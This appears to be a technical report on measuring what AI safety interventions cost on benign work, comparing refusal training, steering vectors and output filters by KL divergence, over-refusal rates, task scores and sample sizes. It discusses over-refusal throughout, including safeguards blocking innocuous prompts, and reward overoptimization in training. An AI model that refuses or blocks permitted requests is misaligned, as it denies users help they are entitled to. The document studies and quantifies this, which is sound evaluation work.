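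LLM judges can also be lenient. Macocco and colleagues' judge gave 72% of texts full marks for following instructions. In 176 cases it gave a 2 where the human rater gave a 1, mostly because the text only defined the topic. For example, when asked to explain a belief, the model explained what beliefs are. In the tests on toxic prompts, the judge's safety training often caused it to return no score for following instructions. The same could happen with borderline prompts, where testers of safety interventions most need a score.

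Human ratings are not automatically a better standard. In the 2019 study by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers approved of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Partly in response, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, held office hours and checked agreement throughout. The training data alone took thousands of hours of labellers' time. An LLM judge costs far less, and Macocco and colleagues cut the cost further by asking for the score before the explanation. This reduced each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10 and also improved agreement with people.

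Hardly any of this human evidence concerns the cost of safety measures. Macocco and colleagues' raters read 200 texts from the tests on toxic language, but they judged whether the text was toxic, not whether the intervention had made it less useful. Half of Izawa and colleagues' coherence pairs involved evil, sycophancy or hallucination, and in all of those the model displayed the trait that a safety intervention would try to suppress. GPT-4 assigned the MT-Bench scores for KL-then-steer. No one in these studies compared answers to benign prompts from before and after refusal training, or rated the response they received when an output filter blocked a harmless request.

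## Comparing interventions and reporting the result

A developer choosing between refusal training, a steering vector and an output filter should tune each one until it prevents the same share of harmful answers, and then compare how the model treats benign prompts. A single KL value isn't enough to choose between them, because different methods produce very different amounts of divergence for the same benefit. The developer also needs refusal counts, task scores and quality ratings, and should usually give these more weight than KL when the results conflict.

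### Why KL can't rank different methods

The best evidence comes from research on improving answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a version of GPT-3 against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one.

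With both methods, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to produce either the rise or the fall. Best-of-n can only pick from answers the original model would write, so its KL grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty, the KL from the original model grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

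The two methods also needed different formulas. With d for the square root of reverse KL, and constants α and β that differ between the methods:

- best-of-n: score = d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: score = d · (α − β · ln d)

By these formulas, best-of-n loses its entire gain when KL reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times.

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is the wrong measure for comparing how much two different methods have optimised a model. Some changes raise KL without affecting the reward, while a tiny, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. KL was much more useful within a single method. For example, models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best scores at almost the same KL.

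*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same kind of curve for methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With GPT-4's preferences as the score, the reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting the training objective for answer length changed the win rates models could reach at a given KL, so KL may not be comparable even between variants of one method.

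For best-of-n, nobody has to estimate KL from samples. Rank all the original model's possible answers to a prompt by score, and let u be the share that score lower than a given answer. The software keeps that answer only if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by n · u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the answers that best-of-n selects gives:

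reverse KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists this formula as an upper bound, along with n − 1 − ln n for forward KL.

| n | Reverse KL (nats per answer) | Forward KL (nats per answer) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 12.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 992 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 59,988 |

The true values can be lower because the derivation assumes that no two answers tie. Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a prompt, a safe one that it gives 99% of the time and an unsafe one. Picking the safest of four draws almost always gives the safe answer, and reverse KL is only 0.01 nats, but the formula gives 0.64. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives another upper bound from ε, the probability that the original model gives the selected answer:

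reverse KL ≤ average of ln[(1 − (1 − ε)^n)/ε]

This gives the correct 0.01 nats in the example. When every answer is very improbable, the estimate is too high by about (n − 1)/n, and the paper proposes another estimator to correct this error.

The three safety interventions differ at least as much as these methods do. Refusal training can leave most answers unchanged and refuse a few prompts, whereas a steering vector may slightly reword every answer. Rewording a filter's fixed message can change its KL more than tenfold.

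### Long agent runs

KL adds up over tokens, so a divergence of 0.001 nats per token comes to 0.4 nats over a 400-token answer but 20 nats over the 20,000 tokens an agent might write during one task. Text the agent reads from files or tools adds nothing to the total, because both models would get the same reply to the same command.

A total divergence of 20 nats over 20,000 tokens could be entirely rounding noise. Yang and colleagues found rounding noise of 0.0011 nats per token, which would add up to 22 nats over that length. This is possible even though a reverse KL of 20 nats means that the modified model's runs are typically about 485 million times as probable under that model as under the reference.

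Averaging per token has the opposite problem. Suppose an agent works in 200 steps of 100 tokens each. At each step, the reference has a one in 10,000 chance of abandoning the task, and the modified model has a one in 500 chance. The two are otherwise identical. Reverse KL is about 0.004 nats per step, or 0.00004 nats per token, which is far below the rounding noise. Yet the modified model abandons 33% of its tasks, compared with 2% for the reference.

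Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for comparing the situations that two agents reach instead of their individual actions. They use the occupancy measure, which is roughly the share of time that an agent spends in situation s taking action a:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

The sum runs over all steps t, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight.

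One of their examples is a controller that gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin and too little on health. The trained controller gives slightly less insulin than the original at each moment, so the two controllers' actions look alike. Over time, though, the patients' glucose levels move far outside the healthy range. Comparing glucose levels immediately reveals this problem, which comparing actions misses.

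The researchers trained controllers with several kinds of penalty for diverging from the original. The table gives the true reward in thousands for two of their simulations, with the best penalty strength in each case. Values closer to zero are better.

| Training | Traffic control | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|
| None (original controller) | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 |
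| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −48.9 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 |

In glucose control, the penalty on actions prevented a disaster but did not improve on the original controller. The penalties on occupancy moved the reward about a third closer to zero. In traffic control, both kinds of penalty worked.

The χ² divergence in the last row averages the ratio of the two probabilities and subtracts 1, whereas KL averages the ratio's logarithm. χ² is therefore much more sensitive to events that the reference almost never produces. If an event's probability rises from one in 10,000 to 5%, it adds 0.31 nats to reverse KL and 25 to χ². If it rises to 5% from one in a million, it adds 0.54 nats to reverse KL and 2,500 to χ². This sensitivity helps in training, but a few rare events can dominate an estimate from a small sample.

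For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two comparisons are equivalent because the whole reply counts as one action. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. They tested penalties on simulated controllers, so their results support the idea but don't show how well it works for measuring safety interventions in language-model agents.

To estimate the divergence, a tester can run both models on the same benign tasks and record what happened in each run, such as which files the agent changed, whether it ran the tests, how often it asked for permission and whether it finished. The tester then compares how often each outcome occurred. When there are too many possible situations to count, the tester can instead train a separate network to tell the two agents' situations apart and estimate the divergence from its output.

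### Measuring the noise first

Before measuring an intervention, the tester should compare the reference with itself by scoring the same text on different hardware or with different batch sizes (the number of texts the hardware processes together). Either change can alter the order in which a chip adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. The resulting KL is the noise floor. An intervention whose average KL is close to the noise floor can still be harmful, as in the case of the agent that abandons its tasks.

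The other measurements need a noise floor too. The reference should answer the benign prompts twice with different random draws, so that the tester can see how much the reference's refusal rate, task scores and quality ratings vary by chance. Every model should also use the same sampling settings. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing the sampling temperature substantially changed safety scores.

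### Comparing at equal safety

An intervention can cause little divergence from the reference model because it does little to prevent harmful answers. To compare interventions fairly, the tester should run each one at several strengths, plot its divergence against the share of harmful answers that remain, and compare the divergences at the same share.

Results from Vishnubhotla and colleagues show how misleading a single setting can be. They trained four small models on harmless tasks, using either ordinary LoRA fine-tuning or SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weight changes to preserve earlier safety training. They then tested the models on 1,840 harmful prompts. These are the results for Llama-8B after training on school maths:

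| Version | Maths accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| LoRA, most accurate version | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |

SafeLoRA lowers accuracy by 19 points if judged by its safest version, but its most accurate version lowers it by less than one point and is nearly as safe.

Whether two models count as equally safe also depends on the prompts and the judge. The Llama-8B models trained on maths ended up safer than the original model on one set of harmful prompts, SORRY-Bench, and less safe on another, BeaverTails-Intent. As Llama-1B trained on general instructions, its harmful answers decreased according to one judge, while its compliance with harmful requests increased according to another. The tester should therefore use the same prompts and judge for every intervention,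 and check whether the ranking holds with a second set of prompts and a second judge.

Safety scores can be wrong when a model's answers stop making sense. After LoRA training on multiple-choice science questions, the rate of harmful answers seemed to rise from 27.0% to 48.7% in Qwen-4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% in Qwen-8B. When the researchers read some of the answers, they found that models trained on such short-answer tasks often replied to harmful prompts with a single letter or word. Llama Guard marked many of these replies unsafe even though they gave no harmful help.

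The researchers recommend always measuring the perplexity of the outputs alongside the safety scores, and they used GPT-2 to do this. High perplexity would flag many incoherent models, but repetitive text can have low perplexity, so someone should also read a sample of the answers. The opposite error is also possible, because a judge that looks for useful details about a crime would find none in gibberish and would rate an intervention that had broken the model as very safe.

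### How many prompts are enough

Ruling out a 0.05% over-refusal rate at 95% confidence takes about 6,000 benign prompts without a single refusal. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no refusals in N prompts is (1 − r)^N. Setting this to 5% with r = 0.0005 gives N = 5,990. A quick approximation is 3/r. The test needs more prompts if it finds any refusals:

| Over-refusal rate to rule out | Prompts needed with no refusals | With one refusal | With two refusals |
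|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,290 |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | 9,490 | 12,590 |

A perfect result on XSTest's 250 safe prompts rules out only rates above about 1.2%.

A model can also fail a test of 6,000 prompts by bad luck. If its true over-refusal rate is 0.01%, it has a 45% chance of refusing at least one prompt. Testers should plan for a larger sample than the minimum and decide its size before they see any results.

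Comparing two interventions takes more prompts than checking one against a limit. A tester needs about 2,300 prompts per intervention to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between over-refusal rates of 1% and 2%, and about 47,000 for rates of 0.05% and 0.1%. Using the same prompts for both interventions usually reduces these numbers, because some prompts are easy or difficult for every version of the model.

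These calculations assume that the prompts are independent draws from the traffic that matters. Six thousand rewordings of 100 requests contain much less information than 6,000 separate requests.

### A worked report

Suppose a developer tests three interventions on the same assistant model (all figures below are invented). The developer tunes each intervention until about 5% of answers to 1,000 attack prompts are harmful, then measures KL and flip rates on the reference model's sampled answers to 10,000 ordinary benign prompts. These answers average 400 tokens. One of the interventions is a filter that shows a fixed message when it blocks an answer, so the developer leaves out its KL.

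| Measurement | Reference against itself | Refusal training | Steering vector | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 1,000 attack prompts | 20% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Coherent answers, 200 of those read by people | 99% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Mean forward KL (nats per token) | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.020 | |
| KL over the first ten tokens, 99th percentile of prompts (nats) | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.9 | |
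| Flip rate | 1.5% | 2.4% | 6.1% | |
| Refusals or blocks, 10,000 ordinary prompts | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Refusals or blocks, 1,000 chemistry prompts | 0.5% | 6% | 1.5% | 15% |
| Average task score | 70.0 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 69.6 |
| Win rate against the reference when both answer | 50.0% | 49.9% | 49.8% | 50% |

The flip rate is included for comparing reports, since KL misorders more pairs of models than the flip rate does when reports use different references and prompts. Total variation would also work. The filter's win rate is 50% by design, because any answer it lets through is the reference model's own.

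The refusal-trained model has less than a sixth of the steered model's mean KL but refuses five times as many ordinary prompts, so KL and over-refusal rank the two interventions differently. Averaging KL over whole answers hides most of the effect on refusals, as in the earlier example where refusals rose from 1% to 5%.

The 99th percentile shows that refusal training adds at least 3 nats over the first ten tokens for the most affected 1% of prompts. If refusals account for all of that divergence, an ordinary answer to these prompts is at most 5% as likely as before, since e^−3 is about 0.05. The steering vector's divergence is spread over most answers, and someone has to read the passages where KL is highest to find out what changed. Suppose they find different wording but the same facts and advice.

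The developer should then give over-refusal more weight than KL, because over-refusal measures how many legitimate requests are refused. With 10,000 comparisons, the steering vector's win rate has a standard error of half a point, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 48.8%. In that case, steering would worsen 2.4 percentage points more answers than it improved. Refusal training wrongly refuses 1.6 percentage points more requests than steering does. Even if refusal training did no damage to the other answers, it would be the better choice only if a slightly worse answer mattered at least two thirds as much as a refusal, so steering is better for most products.

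The choice between steering and the filter is closer. The filter loses only 0.3 points more ordinary requests than steering and doesn't change any of the other answers. At the same pessimistic win rate, the filter is better if a slightly worse answer matters more than an eighth as much as a refusal. More comparisons would narrow the range of plausible win rates. But if many of the users are chemistry students, the filter's 15% blocking rate should rule it out.

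The decision could change if readers of the high-KL passages found that the steered model left out safety warnings or dosages. The developer should then count how often this happened and add the result to the table. If nobody can explain a large divergence, the developer should treat it as an untested change and look for tasks it might affect.

The developer should also write down the thresholds for its decision before running the tests, because otherwise it can easily find a reason to accept a slightly worse result. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that readers couldn't tell how high a score on Anthropic's biology tests would have triggered the company's next risk threshold.

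### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic's recent releases come in pairs that allow a controlled comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the two have identical weights. Fable 5.1, which is available to everyone, has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has more permissive ones for vetted customers. Apart from random variation, any difference between their answers to the same benign prompts must come from the safeguards. Anthropic used the same arrangement in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

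paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that Anthropic listed Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 side by side in a benchmark table. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work on the command line, and a footnote attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards. By paddo's account, the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. If so, the gap is a direct measurement of the safeguards' cost on benign work.

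The system card's executive summary describes the downsides of safety measures in terms of over-refusals and false positives, and gives no KL figures. It reports that the model rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but Anthropic ran that evaluation on Mythos 5.1, so the result mainly reflects the model's training. Fable 5.1's users also face its stricter classifiers, so adding the classifiers' false positives to the model's refusals would better reflect what those users experience.

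Another of the company's cards shows why comparisons need to be made at the same level of safety. In cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Sonnet 5 may have become worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, or it may only have become more cautious. Comparing the models' over-refusal at the same rate of harmful answers would show which.

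Safety tests should cover the whole system, including any fallback model that takes over when the safeguards trigger. paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. Task scores should cover the whole system too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested the earlier Fable 5, the model fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis combined both models' answers into one score. That score is a fair estimate of what users receive, but measuring how much the safeguards changed it would also require the score Fable 5 would have achieved without them.

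Traffic averages can also hide how concentrated a safeguard's effect is. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Anthropic expected the 0.03% of traffic affected by its originally hidden safeguard to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent as much traffic as the average customer, the safeguard would affect roughly 30% or more of their requests.
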